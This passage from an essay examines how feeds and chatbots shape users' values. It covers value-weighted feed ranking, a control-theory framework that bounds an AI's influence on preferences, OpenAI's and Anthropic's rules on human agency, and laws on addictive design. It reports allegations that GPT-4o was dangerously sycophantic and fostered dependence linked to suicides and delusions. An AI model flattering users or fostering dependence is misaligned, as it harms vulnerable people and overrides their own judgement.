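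GPT-4o was about as reliable as a person in its scoring. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while one person's scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

The researchers then tested whether users could recognise the result. In March 2025, 141 Americans answered a questionnaire about their values and four times compared two unlabelled versions of their own X feed. One version kept X's order, and the other ranked the same pool of posts by a value that mattered to the participant. Participants identified the re-ranked version 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right in 90% of trials when the value was caring, but in only 47% when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

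In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Among the 47 who could move all 19 sliders, the new order barely correlated with X's (0.06). The researchers conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a shuffled feed would also barely correlate with X's order, so the recognition tests are better evidence that the sliders did what users intended.

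A feed like this would let people help choose its standards, including ones they don't yet live up to. Someone who always stops to watch pool parties could still ask for more tradition. But each participant used the system in a single session, so nobody knows whether people would keep using it or whether it would change them.

It also does little for someone who hasn't formed a value yet. The Bartók listener had no reason to move any slider before the friend played the recording. Users could also turn down all the values they dislike and never see posts that express them again. The paper suggests limiting how far one person's settings can depart from everyone else's, or mixing in posts that express opposing values but are widely liked.

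### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran start from the idea that preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. All four change over time, partly through people's use of the system that is trying to satisfy them. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat the problem as one of control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering something that keeps moving. At each time t, their model contains:

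- xₜ, the state of the world
- θₜ, the person's preferences, in layers
- bₜ, the person's beliefs about the world
- aₜ, the AI's action
- mₜ, the way the system presents things, such as how it frames options

Together these determine the probabilities of the next world state, preferences and beliefs. Carroll and colleagues' model of Diana and Bob already allowed for people who change. Kanwal and Tran add the layers and separate what the software chooses (a) from what its designers choose (m). This could help an investigator tell whether a change in users came from the ranking or the interface.

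The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within five limits:

| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a set amount |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end of the period, the person has few regrets |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline |
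| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind the person's preferences don't become less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Bounded influence has the most detailed mathematics. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline. The system must satisfy two conditions:

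Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Suppose someone's interest in long books would stay at 6 out of 10 without a feed, but the feed lowers it to 5.8, 5.5, 5.1 and 4.6 over four months. The distances from 6 are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, which add up to 3. If the budget B is 2, the feed exceeds it in the fourth month.

The formula counts the distance again at every step, with the awkward result that a lasting change uses far more of the budget than a passing one. A craze that moves someone by 2 points for one month uses 2, but a love of Bartók that moves them just as far for two years uses 48. Kanwal and Tran intend the second condition to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far someone can be from the baseline at any time.

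Some of the limits make up for weaknesses in others. Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect Bob, because he now believes the conspiracy theories and would endorse having seen them. But his beliefs would have become less accurate, which violates another limit. Inner coherence is harder to defend. A teenager could have it, or score high on self-concept clarity, because they have never questioned their parents' religion, so a system that kept doubts away would do better on this measure.

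Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest to accept because it covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed their preferences about education.

The paper reports no experiment. A company could not apply the limits yet, because Kanwal and Tran do not settle how to measure preferences, how much change to allow, or what the baseline should be.

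### Who would set the limits

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could often be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They accept that comparing people with how they would be if left alone gives the wrong answer when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. A company might instead choose its current feed as the baseline, which would excuse all the effects that feed already has on people.

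Users could set their own limits on how much an AI may change their values, but a fifteen-year-old may have little idea what to choose. A regulator could set the limits for everyone, but few people would want a government to make that decision.

If feeds and chatbots can't be neutral, as Kanwal and Tran argue, somebody should govern their influence. But it doesn't follow that software should try to give people better values. A system can stay within a limit on its influence by estimating how much someone has changed, but to steer them it also needs a target for who they should become and a method for getting them there. That method would still work if a new owner or government changed the target.

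Engagement ranking can also shift the values of millions of people in the same direction, but a company has less reason to defend a shift it never chose. Limits on how much a system influences people's values therefore seem safer than targets for what those values should be, at least for adults. Parents and schools already shape children's values on purpose, but they know the children and have to answer to other people.

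### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI also hesitates to let its models decide what is good for people. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's rules for its models on 29 October 2026. The rules now rest on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take a side just because they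 seem to want to hear it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. For example, a man who walked out of his sister's birthday dinner over a joke she made, and now wants to send her a furious message, might first get a question about what she meant, and then the message if he still wants to send it.

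Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow them. The new guidance on agency includes such defaults, so the maker of a companion app might be able to weaken it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases.

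Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them use it more just to increase engagement. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who cares about them, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they do, Claude should help them learn. Claude should also support people who are upset and help them find support elsewhere.

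Anthropic trains Claude on this document but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from a month before Anthropic published the document, so their findings don't show how well it works.

Both companies refer to what people would want on reflection, which gives little guidance for teenagers who are still working that out.

### Laws on addictive design, children and companion chatbots

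Most laws and lawsuits in this area target addiction, deception and harm to children, and few address how people form values.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans showing minors ads based on profiling, and requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to meet this requirement. They recommend turning off autoplay, streaks and push notifications for minors by default. They also recommend ranking posts for minors more by what they say they want than by what they do, which comes close to addressing the critics' concern.

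The Commission has also acted against addictive design. In August 2024 TikTok promised to withdraw a scheme in the EU that gave people points for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Act.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only if it distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would seldom cover a feed that slowly narrowed someone's interests. The age restrictions in the EU KIDS Act are still only proposed, but Australia has required major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts since December 2025.

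California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Legislators removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot. New York has required similar reminders and suicide procedures since November 2025.

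Another California law restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors whose parents have not consented. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. That rule addressed something unusually close to Nguyen's worry about value capture, although the law was aimed at addiction.

American lawsuits against OpenAI have concerned more immediate injuries. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in a California court, accusing it of designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. Seven more suits, filed in November over suicides and delusions, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

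State officials have warned of the same dangers. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, wrote to the company about the safety of young users. In December, dozens of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI and other developers do more to prevent sycophantic and delusional answers.

Courts require proof of an injury and its cause, and a young man who believes that a feed left him with no lasting interests would have trouble proving either. Laws against addictive design may still help people form values by giving them more time away from the feed, but they don't ensure that people have anything better to do with that time.

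### Less use, user resistance and power over values

Companies have a financial reason to resist many of these changes. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when researchers gave them chronological feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* acknowledges that platforms often choose which features to launch based on engagement, and predicts that they will add values to engagement ranking rather than replace it. Some changes may cost companies little. The paper cites early evidence that moving antidemocratic posts down a feed had no measurable effect on engagement.

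Users may resist too. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge rated their altered feeds slightly worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for subscribers within days. Some of the people who complained had grown attached to it. The complaints could mean that users knew what was good for them, or that using GPT-4o had led them to want flattery.

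User controls also take effort to use. Some participants with all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, while others were frustrated that they could move only a few. If most people never move the sliders, the company that chooses the default settings still decides which values the feed promotes.

Governments could make that choice instead. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction and require providers to let people turn personalised recommendations off. They also require providers to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". These rules address values directly, but the state decides which ones count. The researchers who built the sliders recognise that platforms or governments could use their method to force values on people. For example, a ministry could set everyone's weight for obeying rules to 1 instead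 of letting each user choose.
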